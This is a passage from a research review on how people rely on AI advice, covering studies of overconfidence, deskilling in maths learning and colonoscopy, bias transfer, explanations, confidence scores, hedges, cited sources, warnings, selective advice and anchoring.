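In Study 2, people also rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. Without AI or money, average confidence was 30 and people got 28 per cent of the questions right, so on average their confidence roughly matched their accuracy. With AI, confidence rose to 76 while accuracy fell to 10 per cent. Shaw and Nave found a much smaller rise in confidence, about 12 points in their first study, but their unaided participants were already overconfident about the puzzles.

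These figures don't show how well people judge themselves when AI helps them, because anyone who trusts an AI that is almost always wrong will end up overconfident. In research published in 2025, Daniela Fernandes, Robin Welsch and colleagues had 246 people use ChatGPT on 20 logic questions from the American law school admission test. Participants scored about three points higher than a comparison population from earlier research but overestimated their own scores by about four points. Those who knew more about AI were more confident and judged their scores less accurately. A second study with 452 people produced similar results.

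People may be mistaking what the AI knows for what they know themselves. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* cites a similar effect from a 2015 study by Matthew Fisher and colleagues, in which searching the internet led people to overrate how well they could explain things. A simpler explanation for the law-test result is that participants overestimated ChatGPT's accuracy. Someone who thinks it gets 19 out of 20 questions right, and copies all its answers, will expect to score 19 even if she doesn't overrate her own logic.

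### Practice that the AI replaces

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, tested how people perform after losing access to an AI assistant. Online participants were given 12 fraction problems, and some had GPT-5 in a sidebar, already supplied with the solutions. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone three more problems. People who had had access to the assistant solved 57 per cent of these, compared with 74 per cent for people who had worked alone. They also skipped 20 per cent, compared with 11 per cent for the others, although there was no penalty for a wrong answer.

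The researchers recognised that the comparison was unfair. They had excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but weak participants in the AI group could meet that standard by copying from the AI. This rule and a simple attention check removed 43 people from the group that worked alone but only six from the AI group.

In a second experiment, Liu and colleagues screened people with a short test before anyone had AI. Among the 585 who remained, the AI group solved 71 per cent of the final problems and the group without AI solved 77 per cent. The difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant. So there is good evidence that using AI impaired performance immediately afterwards, by about six points rather than 17, but weaker evidence that it made people give up more easily.

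In the AI group, 61 per cent said they had used the assistant mainly to get answers, and they solved 65 per cent of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76 per cent, about as many as the group without AI. The groups had done similarly well on the screening test, but people chose how to use the assistant, and those who asked for hints may have been keener to learn. Participants who had the assistant but said they never used it solved 89 per cent, compared with 77 per cent for those who had no assistant. Both had practised alone, so the difference probably comes from the kind of people who chose to ignore the AI.

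People who worked alone also got more practice, so the experiment does not show that asking an AI damages an ability someone already has. The final problems came minutes after the assisted ones, and pay did not depend on accuracy, so the result may not hold after a longer gap or when people have a stronger reason to try.

In a longer experiment, published in 2025, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues studied about 1,000 high-school students. According to the summary in *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, students with unrestricted access to GPT-4 did 48 per cent better on practice problems but 17 per cent worse in a later exam without it. They did not realise they had learned less. A version designed to tutor students instead of giving them answers reduced the harm.

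### Ten years of maths problems

*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) also looks for this pattern outside experiments, in records from ALEKS, an online platform for learning mathematics. The main data cover 3.2 million attempts to learn a topic between 2015 and 2025, by students from about age ten to college. The records do not show who used AI, so the researchers compared word problems, which a student can paste into a chatbot and copy back the answer, with graph problems, which are harder to give to a chatbot because the student has to read a plot and manipulate it on the screen.

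A new version of the platform or a weaker cohort of students should affect both kinds of problem. The researchers therefore estimated

(change in time on word problems) − (change in time on graph problems)

after ChatGPT's release in late 2022. Because people took up AI gradually, they modelled the difference as growing each quarter. Among college students, time on word problems fell by 2.8 per cent a quarter relative to graph problems, or 26.9 per cent over eleven quarters. The fall was 31.3 per cent in high school and 9.0 per cent in middle school. The youngest students showed no detectable change.

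A separate set of 12.2 million response times came from a college placement test that students take either under supervision or on their own. Time on word problems fell by 11.6 per cent relative to graph problems when students were unsupervised, but did not fall when they were supervised. This is strong evidence that many students were using AI, because if they had simply become quicker at word problems, they should have been quicker under supervision too.

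The researchers measured learning with 6,698 answers from supervised placement tests, using only questions that the software had assigned at random. The odds of a correct answer to a word problem fell by 25 per cent relative to graph problems. Students who would otherwise have got 60 per cent right would get about 53 per cent. The estimated fall in odds is imprecise, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 2 to 44 per cent. In unsupervised tests the odds rose by 85 per cent, presumably because students used AI during the test.

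The fall under supervision and the rise without it could have different causes, although the researchers argue that only AI explains both. Cheating would explain the rise, while weaker reading after the pandemic school closures, for example, could have made word problems harder under supervision. The accuracy data start in the third quarter of 2020, so they don't show how students did before the pandemic.

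The study times and test answers also come from different groups of students, so nobody can check whether the students who rushed their practice later did badly. Four of the five researchers work for McGraw Hill, which owns ALEKS. Their finding that ALEKS students were learning less is unfavorable to the company, but they also recommend more of the interactive problems that such platforms offer.

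### Endoscopists on days without AI

Experts could lose skills they stop using. Defenders of the System 0 account cite the finding that habitual GPS users become worse at navigating. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* found only one study with direct evidence on whether clinicians get worse at working without AI after using it.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish clinics that began using AI to mark possible polyps on the screen at the end of 2021. The AI was on some days and off on others. The study compared only colonoscopies done without AI, from the three months before it was introduced and the three months after. All 19 endoscopists had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies each.

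They found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients before the AI was introduced and in 22.4 per cent of 648 patients afterwards. This fall of six percentage points is unlikely to be due to chance. They found an average of 0.062 advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, per colonoscopy before and 0.063 after, but these were too rare for a precise comparison.

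This kind of comparison measures the effect of the AI plus that of everything else that changed over the same months. The later patients were somewhat younger, which should lower the detection rate, and more of them were men, which should raise it. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex, and the odds of finding an adenoma were still about 31 per cent lower after the AI was introduced. They could not fully adjust for why patients had come, because the reason was unknown for more than a third. *Augmentation or erosion?* also notes that detection may vary with the season or may already have been falling.

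Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre (2025), pointed out that the number of colonoscopies also rose, from 795 to 1,382 when those done with AI are included. Busier endoscopists may have spent less time looking during each one. The study had no comparison group of similar clinics that did not use AI over the same months, so the six-point fall in detection might have happened without AI.

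Even if the AI was the cause, the endoscopists may have kept their skill but fallen into the habit of waiting for the AI's marks, even on days when there were none. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues, 2025), a letter with the same title as the study, suggests that doctors redirect their attention to other parts of the examination when AI takes over the search for polyps. The study doesn't show this "skill reallocation", as the letter claims, because it found no other part of the work that improved.

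In their reply to van de Sande and colleagues and other critics, Budzyń and two co-authors described the study as a way of generating hypotheses. They also pointed out that a trial of the AI will exaggerate its benefit if doctors work with it on some days and without it on others, and using it makes them less attentive on the days without it.

A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). It followed 13 endoscopists before AI was introduced, while they used it and after it was removed. The table gives the percentage of colonoscopies in which they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

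| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI clearly helped the inexperienced group while they had it. After its removal, neither group differed significantly from where it had started. The inexperienced group then averaged 36.3 per cent, partly because the three members who had found polyps least often at the start performed few colonoscopies after the removal. The group's apparent partial gain almost disappeared when Pedersen and colleagues allowed for differences between endoscopists.

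The two studies may both be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped, so Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may wear off. The experienced Norwegians may also never have relied on the AI, since it didn't help them find more polyps. The inexperienced group practised for well over a year between the first and last phases, and ordinary learning could have hidden some loss of skill. Three of its members contributed so few colonoscopies to the last phase that a modest loss could also have gone unnoticed.

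### Biases that remain after the AI has gone

People can also repeat an AI's mistakes after they stop using it. In 2023 Lucía Vicente and Helena Matute published three experiments in which participants decided whether tissue samples showed signs of an invented disease. Each sample was a pattern of dark and light cells, and the answer depended on which colour was more common. The AI consistently misclassified samples that were 40 per cent dark and 60 per cent light, and participants who had its advice tended to make the same error. When they later classified samples without the AI, they still made this error more often than people who had never had its advice.

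Moshe Glickman and Tali Sharot, whose paper appeared online in late 2024, showed how a small human bias can grow when an AI learns from biased judgements. People saw each set of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether the faces were, on average, more sad or more happy. Half of the sets were sad, but people called about 53 per cent of all the sets sad. An algorithm trained on these judgements did so for about 65 per cent. New participants then judged each set, saw the algorithm's judgement and could change their minds. Their first judgements, made before they saw the algorithm's judgement of that set, shifted from about 50 per cent sad to about 56 per cent.

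Glickman and Sharot found no comparable shift when people interacted with other people. Part of the reason is that the algorithm was more biased than the human partners. People were also less willing to change their minds in response to a human partner than in response to the algorithm.

These participants had only the AI's verdicts to show them where the line between sad and happy fell, so they may have tried to learn from them. Learning from a partner is reasonable when the partner is accurate. In another of Glickman and Sharot's experiments, people estimated what share of a cloud of dots was moving to the right. Working with a biased algorithm made people more biased, but their own first estimates became more accurate when the algorithm was accurate.

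### When unaided work improves

Practice with AI can also leave people better at working alone. Benjamin Lira, Angela Duckworth and colleagues reported in 2025 that people who practised writing cover letters with an AI tool improved more on a later test without it than people who had practised alone. Forecasters the researchers asked beforehand had expected the opposite. The people who used AI also spent less time and effort on the practice, and their advantage was still there a day later.

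A follow-up experiment suggests why. Participants who only read an AI-written letter, without being able to edit it, did as well on the test as those who had used the tool. They seem to have learned from a good example. This may explain why Liu and colleagues found a different result with fraction problems, since an answer doesn't show how to solve the problem in the way that a finished cover letter shows how to write one. GPT-5 could have explained the steps, but most people used it mainly to get the answer.

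The AI's role can matter even within one subject. Gregory Kestin and colleagues compared an AI tutor with an active-learning physics class at Harvard in an experiment with 194 students, published in 2025. Students learned considerably more from the tutor, in less time. The researchers had given the tutor worked solutions and instructed it to lead students through them one step at a time. The experiment shows that an AI can teach well, but because it compared the tutor with a class, it can't show whether students would have learned as much by working through the same solutions without the AI.

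The longest record comes from the board game Go. In 2023 Minkyu Shin and colleagues published an analysis of 5.8 million moves by professional players between 1950 and 2021. Move quality had changed little for decades, but it rose after an AI beat one of the world's best players in 2016. Players can't consult an AI during a match, so they made these decisions unaided, though many now study with AI between matches. This is another before-and-after comparison, and the researchers graded the moves with a Go program, so players who imitated AI would have scored well partly for that reason. However, imitating a program that reliably beats the best humans is likely to make a Go player stronger.

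## What the AI shows: explanations, confidence and sources

An AI can present the same answer with reasons, a confidence level, links to sources or a warning that it makes mistakes. Designers usually add these features to help people accept right answers and reject wrong ones. In experiments, some of the features have made people more willing to accept answers in general, or less willing, without making them better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

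### Explanations that persuade

A person who sees why an AI recommends an answer should notice when the reasons are poor. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) tested this with more than 1,500 people in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* Some judged whether reviews of beers or books were mostly positive or negative, and others answered logic questions from the American law school admission test. The researchers chose questions on which the AI was about as accurate as people, so that nobody could do much better just by copying it.

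Everyone who had the AI saw its answer and a confidence score. Some people also saw an explanation, which was highlighted passages for the reviews and a written argument of one or two sentences for the logic questions. On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82 per cent of the time and the AI 84 per cent. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence score reached 89 per cent, and those who also saw highlights supporting that answer reached 88 per cent. Explanations made no significant difference to overall accuracy on the other two tasks either.

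These averages combine two opposite effects. On the beer reviews and the logic questions, explanations of the AI's answer raised accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong. The design of the logic questions suggests a reason. The researchers wrote a supporting argument for every option, including the wrong ones, and kept the tone and length the same. When the AI was wrong, participants therefore read a plausible case for the wrong option and had to find the flaw themselves.

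Bansal and colleagues also showed people an argument for the AI's second choice whenever its confidence was low. People then agreed with the AI less often in those cases, but their overall accuracy did not improve significantly. People who doubted the AI's answer did not necessarily know the right one, and they never saw the second argument when the AI made a mistake with high confidence.

Explanations from language models have a similar effect. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people eight factual questions, each with two possible answers, and showed them responses from a fictional AI assistant that was wrong half the time. Explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong responses. People relied less on a wrong response when its explanation contradicted itself. In an earlier part of the research,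 for example, ChatGPT stated that Paris had hosted the Summer Olympics more often than Tokyo and also that each had hosted them twice. Such contradictions can help readers notice a mistake, but some wrong answers come with consistent explanations.

### Explanations that people can check

Suppose a tenant asks a chatbot whether her 40-page lease allows her to keep a dog. The chatbot wrongly says yes, and gives one of two explanations:

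- The lease is relaxed about how tenants use the flat, and landlords in the area usually accept dogs.
- Clause 31, on page 22, allows the tenant to keep one dog.

The first explanation sounds reasonable, but she can check it only by reading the whole lease. With the second, she can turn to page 22 and find that clause 31 allows only guide dogs. Both explanations support the same wrong answer, but the second cuts the checking time from an hour to a minute.

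Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they let people verify the AI's answer. They compare this to computer science problems whose solutions are slow to find but quick to check. Sometimes the check may confirm an answer but be unable to refute it. If an AI cites clause 31 of a lease as allowing a dog and the clause does not, another clause still might.

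To support their argument, Fok and Weld sorted 29 results from earlier experiments. In the five where they judged that the explanation let people check the AI's answer, people with the AI outperformed both people alone and the AI alone. That happened in only three of the other 24, and in those three it also happened when people saw just the AI's answer and confidence score, so the explanations may have added nothing. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld classified the experiments when the results were already known. Some of their classifications are also debatable. They counted written reasons as checkable for trivia questions but not for law school logic questions, where a careful reader might be able to check each step.

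*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) tested whether the effort of checking an AI's advice affects how much people over-rely on it. In five experiments, 731 people worked on mazes with four possible exits, only one of them correct. The AI suggested an exit and was right about 80 per cent of the time. Some participants also saw a highlighted path to the suggested exit, and this path passed through a wall whenever the AI was wrong.

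In small and medium-sized mazes, the highlighted path made no clear difference to how often people accepted wrong suggestions. In the largest mazes, which were 50 squares by 50, it reduced this over-reliance. Tracing a line through a maze of that size is much easier than solving it, whereas a small maze takes little effort either way. When the AI gave the same path as written directions ("left, up, right"), people accepted wrong suggestions about as often as they did with no explanation. They accepted fewer wrong suggestions when a correct answer earned 50 cents instead of one cent. These results fit the rule that a check is worth making when its expected benefit outweighs the effort it takes.

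In one version, the highlighted path turned blue after crossing a wall, and nobody accepted a wrong suggestion. Only 15 people saw this version, and a real AI could seldom offer it, because software that can detect the illegal step could correct the answer instead. Even the ordinary highlighted paths were unusually helpful because every wrong answer came with a visible error, whereas a language model's explanation of a wrong answer may contain no obvious mistake.

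An explanation can also look checkable without being reliable. In the trivia tournament that Gor and colleagues studied, teams tended to choose suggestions whose explanations contained quotations or repeated words from the question, though the best predictors of a right answer were coherent reasoning and a correct understanding of the question. Teams did abandon their own wrong answers 12 per cent more often when they saw explanations that cited specific clues. But the researchers did not assign explanations at random, so the agents that cited clues may also have been better in other ways.

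### What a confidence score means

An AI can express confidence as a number ("85 per cent") or through a verbal hedge ("I think", "possibly"). Fluent wording can also convey confidence even when the AI states none, because an answer without hedges sounds certain.

A numerical confidence score is *calibrated* if it matches how often the AI is right. When a calibrated AI gives answers with 80 per cent confidence, 80 per cent of them are correct. The table shows two invented AIs that each gave 100 answers at three levels of confidence.

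| Stated confidence | Calibrated AI: right answers in 100 | Overconfident AI: right answers in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60 | 50 |
| 80% | 80 | 60 |
| 95% | 95 | 70 |

Someone who accepts every answer with a score of at least 90 per cent will accept five wrong answers in every 100 from the first AI and 30 from the second. The second AI's more confident answers are still more often right, so its scores could be useful to someone who learned that "95 per cent" meant 70.

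Calibration alone does not make confidence scores useful. An AI that is right 78 per cent of the time and attaches a score of 78 per cent to every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its scores do not help users decide which answers to check.

Some of Bansal's participants used the scores in this way. Of the 90 who mentioned them when describing how they had used the AI, about a quarter had a fixed cut-off. One wrote of the AI, which was called Marvin, "If Marvin was above 85% confidence, I took his word for it." Most cut-offs were between 80 and 100 per cent. Such cut-offs would have been riskier with the review AI's original scores, which were poorly calibrated until the researchers corrected them. The experiment can't show how much the scores helped, because no group saw the AI's answers without them.

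Comparing confidence scores from different AIs can also mislead. One trivia question asked for the element midway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table. The team correctly guessed nitrogen. One of its agents also answered nitrogen, with 87 per cent confidence, but the other answered carbon with 93 per cent. The team ignored the higher score and kept its answer. When teams in the tournament based a decision on confidence scores, they were right only 52.3 per cent of the time. This figure rests on few cases, because teams relied on confidence in only about 2 per cent of the decisions in which they revised an answer with the AI's help.

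### Hedges and plain statements

Language models have tended to express little doubt. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026), a paper on how language models communicate risk, cites research from 2025 in which models favoured decisive answers and used few hedges. It also cites a 2023 study in which models reported an average confidence of 94 per cent, whatever the quality of their explanations. Newer models may do better, but users of any model still have to work out what a hedge means.

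One solution is to tie each phrase to a probability. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) does this with averages from earlier research on how people interpret 35 expressions, from "impossible" to "definite". But *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) points out that readers' interpretations vary widely. If one person takes "probably" to mean 60 per cent and another takes it to mean 85, the phrase can be calibrated for the average reader and still mislead both.

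The effect of an AI's hedging varies between languages. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) recruited bilingual speakers of English and either French, German or Japanese. Each participant saw difficult geography questions with only the opening words of an AI's reply, such as "I think it's", and chose whether to rely on the reply or look up the answer. Participants relied on strongly worded replies about 65 per cent of the time. They relied less on hedged replies, but Japanese hedges reduced reliance less than English ones did. The researchers also found that the models hedged more in Japanese, but the weaker effect of Japanese hedges partly cancels the benefit.

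Rathi and colleagues also measured how often strongly worded answers were wrong. GPT-4o, the best of the three models they tested, answered multiple-choice exam questions and had to express its certainty in each answer. Across five languages, 15 per cent of its strongly worded answers were wrong. They multiplied this kind of error rate by the rate of reliance to estimate the risk that someone would rely on a wrong answer:

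English: 0.113 × 0.663 ≈ 7.5 per cent

Japanese: 0.149 × 0.789 ≈ 11.7 per cent

The two rates come from different questions, so these are only rough estimates. It is also unclear whether people relied too much on the strongly worded answers. If 85 per cent of these answers are right, someone who relies on 65 per cent of them and looks up the rest may be quite cautious, unless looking things up is very easy or mistakes have serious consequences.

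Leaving out statements of confidence doesn't remove the problem. According to earlier work that Rathi and colleagues cite, people rely on plain statements ("The answer is...") even more than on strongly worded ones. Mark Steyvers and colleagues reported in 2025 that people who read language models' usual explanations overestimated how often the models were right, and that longer explanations raised people's confidence but were no more accurate. When the researchers adjusted the wording to reflect each model's internal confidence, people became better at judging which answers were right.

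So hedges can help, as long as they appear more often on wrong answers than on right ones. Experiments on hedging have had mixed results. *U-Lens* (2026), a paper on helping users handle uncertainty in long chatbot answers, cites studies in which expressing uncertainty in words changed people's trust, reliance and performance. Rathi and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Xu, Song and Lee in which a medium level of expressed uncertainty increased trust, which would be harmful if the answers were poor. The review *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* lists a study in which showing the AI's uncertainty had no effect on appropriate reliance.

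### Sources that people may not open

A link to a source makes an answer easier to check, but only if the reader opens it. Before their experiment with Theta, Kim and colleagues watched 16 people answer questions with ChatGPT in June 2024. ChatGPT supplied sources in about half of the tasks, often only because the participant had asked for them. Participants checked the sources in 30 of the 47 tasks that had them. When ChatGPT was wrong and participants checked its sources, they reached the right answer seven times and repeated its mistake four times. One participant first accepted its answer to a puzzle about grains of rice on a Go board, then learned from the sources that ChatGPT had assumed the wrong board size.

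These people were thinking aloud in front of a researcher, so they probably checked more than they would have alone. Those who checked may also have been more careful in general. The experiment with Theta avoids this second problem because the researchers randomly chose which answers came with sources. People relied less on wrong answers when they included sources.

In everyday use, few people seem to click on the sources an AI cites. The Pew Research Center analysed the web browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. When a Google results page included an AI summary, people clicked on a link in the summary in only 1 per cent of visits. This suggests that experiments in which people study one answer at a time may overstate how much sources protect them. The low rate is not necessarily a sign of excessive trust, since many searches concern trivial matters.

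Links to sources could do harm if users don't open them. Kim's interviewees were generally more confident when ChatGPT supplied sources, and less confident when they found that a link was broken or irrelevant. Someone who never opens the links may become more confident without finding out whether the sources support the answer.

### Warnings and stated error rates

Chatbots often carry a general warning that they make mistakes. The warning applies equally to right and wrong answers, so it may make people doubt both. Suppose a person and an AI disagree on 100 questions with two possible answers, and the AI is right on 80 of them. The person would normally accept all the AI's answers, but a warning leads her to reject one in ten, right or wrong. She avoids two errors and makes eight new ones. To improve her accuracy, the warning would have to make her more suspicious of wrong answers than of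 right ones.

In 2025, Jessica Bo, Sophia Wan and Ashton Anderson tested a disclaimer and two other changes to a language model's advice with 400 people, who answered logic questions and estimated quantities from images. The changes reduced over-reliance but generally didn't improve appropriate reliance. People may have become more sceptical of all the advice without getting better at telling when it was wrong. A general warning can also have too little effect. The students in Skitka's study followed most of their aid's wrong instructions even though they knew it could be wrong.

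Warnings about particular answers are more likely to produce selective doubt. In the second trial with AI-trained physicians, those who saw a rating beside each of ChatGPT's recommendations scored higher. But half of the recommendations contained errors, so scepticism towards all of them might also have raised scores. To tell which happened, researchers would need to compare the physicians' scores on sound and flawed recommendations separately.

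A stated error rate is more informative than a general notice because people can use it to judge how much doubt is reasonable. Ming Yin and colleagues found in 2019 that a model's stated accuracy affected how much people trusted it, but that this effect depended on the accuracy they then observed. Even a correct rate is only an average, so people can use it to estimate how often to expect a mistake but not to identify which answers are wrong.

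### Equally accurate AIs with different errors

People may rely on two AIs very differently even when both are right equally often. In a November 2025 study, von Felten and colleagues gave each participant advice from two AIs on diagnosing invented patients. They had trained one AI on equal numbers of cold, influenza and dengue fever cases and the other mostly on dengue cases, an example of *class imbalance*. They selected 30 right and 30 wrong diagnoses from each AI, so the advice from both was right half the time, but the second AI suggested dengue much more often.

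| | Balanced AI | Dengue-heavy AI |
|---|---|---|
| Relative AI reliance | 0.55 | 0.12 |
| Relative self-reliance | 0.58 | 0.75 |

With the dengue-heavy AI, participants were better at keeping their own correct answers but seldom switched to the AI's correct ones. Von Felten and colleagues suggest that people noticed the AI's bias and stopped following its advice, even when it was correct. If so, the visible pattern of errors reduced over-reliance but greatly increased under-reliance.

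The low figure may also be due to what the researchers told participants about dengue. They said it was very rare in Europe, because they also wanted to study *base-rate neglect*, the tendency to give too little weight to how common something is, but it was far from rare among the invented patients. A participant who took the description seriously had good reason to reject a diagnosis of dengue, yet the study counted this as a mistake whenever the patient did have it.

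The dengue-heavy AI still influenced participants. As the session went on, they chose dengue more often even in their first answers, before they saw the advice for that patient. With the balanced AI, they chose dengue less often in their first answers over time. People can therefore reject most of an AI's corrections and still absorb its bias, much as Vicente and Matute's participants repeated an AI's mistakes after they stopped receiving its advice.

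Bansal's experiment allows a similar comparison because the AI was right on 84 per cent of both the beer and the book reviews, but most of its mistakes on the book reviews were easy for people to see. Among the participants whose comments the researchers analysed, about 30 per cent said they had mostly ignored the AI on the book reviews, compared with 23 per cent on the beer reviews. One person stopped taking its advice on books after two wrong answers, while another began following it on every beer review after making several mistakes alone. The book reviews were also the only task where explanations raised accuracy when the AI was wrong, by about five percentage points. Bansal and colleagues suggest that people who had seen the AI make obvious mistakes were harder to persuade.

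## How the work is arranged: timing, forced thinking, feedback and oversight rules

An organisation can change how people work with an AI even if it cannot change what the AI displays. The organisation can decide which cases get advice, whether people answer before seeing it, what they must do before accepting it, and what feedback they get afterwards. Some of these arrangements reduce over-reliance, but often partly by making people reject good advice as well.

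### Choosing which cases get advice

In most of the experiments described so far, the AI advised on every case. A system can instead sort cases by the AI's confidence. It decides high-confidence cases itself and leaves the rest to a person, who gets no advice on low-confidence cases and sees the AI's advice only on those in between.

Suppose a housing office has to decide which of 1,000 applicants qualify for a grant. The table uses invented figures to show how many decisions are right under each arrangement.

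| AI's confidence | Cases | AI alone | Person alone | Person with advice | Best arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 500 | 490 | 450 | 475 | AI decides: 490 |
| Medium | 300 | 255 | 240 | 264 | Person with advice: 264 |
| Low | 200 | 110 | 150 | 136 | Person alone: 150 |
| All | 1,000 | 855 | 840 | 875 | 904 |

If the office showed advice on every case, it would get 875 right. Dividing the cases raises this to 904. Fifteen of the additional correct decisions come from high-confidence cases, where staff would have overruled correct advice more often than wrong advice. The other 14 come from low-confidence cases, where wrong advice would have misled them. Someone who always knew when to believe the AI would gain nothing from the division, because wrong advice wouldn't harm their decisions.

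The office can set its thresholds only if it knows the figures in the table, so staff have to decide some cases without advice and somebody has to establish the right answers. The AI's confidence must also match its accuracy. If the AI got fewer than 475 of the high-confidence cases right and staff still got 475 right, the office would do better to leave a person in charge of those cases. Nobody looks at the ten high-confidence applicants whom the AI gets wrong, so the office would also need an appeal process or regular spot checks.

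In 2023 Krishnamurthy Dvijotham and colleagues tested a rule of this kind, called CoDoC, on past records from British breast screening. For each scan, the rule used the AI's confidence score to choose between the AI's verdict and the radiologists'. Compared with the usual system of two readers, it would have produced 25 per cent fewer false alarms without missing more cancers, and cut the radiologists' work by 66 per cent. These estimates come from past decisions, so they depend on radiologists reading the remaining scans as they did before.

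In 2023, Gali Noti and Yiling Chen tested selective advice on people making decisions about defendants awaiting trial. Their system learned when its advice was likely to improve on a person's own judgement and showed it only then. People made better decisions with this system than with fixed rules about when to show advice.

Withholding advice may also change how people treat the advice they do get. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, gave 455 people eight personal finance decisions, each with two good options and several poor ones. People chose an option, saw the AI's response and could then change their minds. Some had an AI that advised every time. Others were told that their AI advised only when its input was likely to help. It gave no advice on two decisions, which the researchers had picked at random.

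Both groups received advice on the last two decisions. Among people who rated their own financial skills highly, those whose AI had sometimes withheld advice accepted 53.3 per cent of this advice, compared with 38.2 per cent for those whose AI had always advised. Among everyone else, the figures were 68.1 and 73.4 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. According to Wolczynski and colleagues, the self-rated experts whose AI had sometimes withheld advice accepted more because they had saved effort by weighing fewer recommendations.

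The advice always pointed to a good option, but often the person had already chosen the other good one, so accepting it did not necessarily improve the decision. On the two decisions where one AI held back, the other AI recommended that people switch to a different good option even when their choice was already good. The difference may also have arisen because the self-rated experts lost patience with an adviser that contradicted them for no reason.

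People can also choose when to use an AI. Gor and colleagues studied nine trivia teams that could mute their AI agents. The teams usually muted them too late, but the researchers estimate that eight of the nine still scored more points than they would have by leaving the agents on. Those eight teams achieved 79 per cent of the gain possible with perfect foresight. The ninth team, which had strong players, muted its agents too readily and lost right answers that the agents would have given.

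### Whether the person answers first

*Anchoring* is people's tendency to stay close to the first answer they encounter. They may anchor on the AI's answer if they see it first, or on their own if they answer before seeing it.

In public offices, officials usually see the AI's advice before they make a decision. In Catalonia, for example, a system called RisCanvi rates how likely an inmate is to reoffend, and prison officials then confirm or change the rating. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) cites research in which officials disagreed with the system only 3.2 per cent of the time, although only 18 per cent of the inmates it classed as high-risk went on to reoffend. This looks like anchoring but doesn't prove it, because the officials never recorded a judgement of their own, and many ratings may be easy ones that they would have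 reached alone.

Agudo and colleagues imitated this process in two experiments. In the first, 150 Spanish adults judged three invented criminal cases from witness statements, with help from a fictitious AI. The AI's assessment agreed with the statements in the first two cases and contradicted them in the third. This wrong assessment reduced accuracy, particularly among people who saw it before making their own judgement. Part of this difference was inevitable, because people can't be misled by an assessment they haven't seen. People also had little chance to benefit from seeing the AI's assessment first, because the statements already pointed clearly to the right verdict.

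Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, looked for both kinds of anchoring in 19 veterinary radiologists. Each radiologist examined X-rays of 40 dogs and marked which of 33 possible findings were present in each dog. An AI rated its confidence in every finding and put a red flag beside those at 60 per cent or more. Eleven radiologists saw the AI's output from the start, and eight saw it only after recording their own diagnoses.

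The researchers could measure the flag's effect by comparing findings the AI rated just below and just above the 60 per cent cut-off. These should look much alike, but only those above it were flagged. Radiologists who saw the AI from the start marked 20 per cent of the findings just below the cut-off as present, and 48 per cent of those just above it. For radiologists who answered first, the figures were 25 and 40 per cent. The flag therefore seems to have influenced radiologists more when they saw it before they had an answer.

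The radiologists who answered first anchored on their own diagnoses instead. They changed only 5 per cent of the diagnoses that conflicted with the AI's flags, although the AI was more accurate than they were. The next table covers the findings on which the researchers expected experts to agree most, which therefore had the most reliable correct answers.

| Radiologists | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong |
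|---|---|---|
| Saw the AI from the start | 96% | 62% |
| Answered first | 94% | 66% |

Answering first apparently protected radiologists from some wrong advice but also reduced the benefit of right advice. Across all the findings, the two groups were almost equally accurate, at 90 and 91 per cent. Overall accuracy is a poor measure here, because only 7 per cent of the possible findings were present, so a radiologist who marked every finding absent would have scored 93 per cent. With so few participants, the differences of two and four points in the table could also be due to chance.

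Answering first did not make the radiologists noticeably slower, but they found the AI less useful. Fogliato and colleagues also cite mixed results from experiments with lay people. In their own earlier experiment, the order made no detectable difference, but in one by Ben Green and Yiling Chen, answering first made predictions slightly more accurate.

Anchoring on the AI's answer can help if the AI is much more accurate than the person. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) gave 70 American physicians difficult diagnostic cases and a version of GPT-4 set up to compare its reasoning with theirs. Physicians who made their own assessment first scored 75 per cent before seeing the AI's opinion and 82 per cent afterwards. Those who consulted the AI first scored 85 per cent, but the three-point difference could be due to chance. The AI alone scored 87 per cent.

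Physicians who consulted the AI first scored nearly nine points higher on the final diagnosis and the patient's next steps than those who consulted it second. This fits the idea that they stayed closer to a good answer. The researchers planted no errors, so the trial can't show how the two orders compare when the AI is wrong.

Everett and colleagues also noticed signs that the AI was anchoring on the physicians' assessments. They had instructed it to analyse each case independently first, but the transcripts suggested that it did not always do so. A second opinion is worth less if the first has influenced it, so an organisation that asks people to answer before they see the AI's advice should also hide their answers from the AI until it has given its own.

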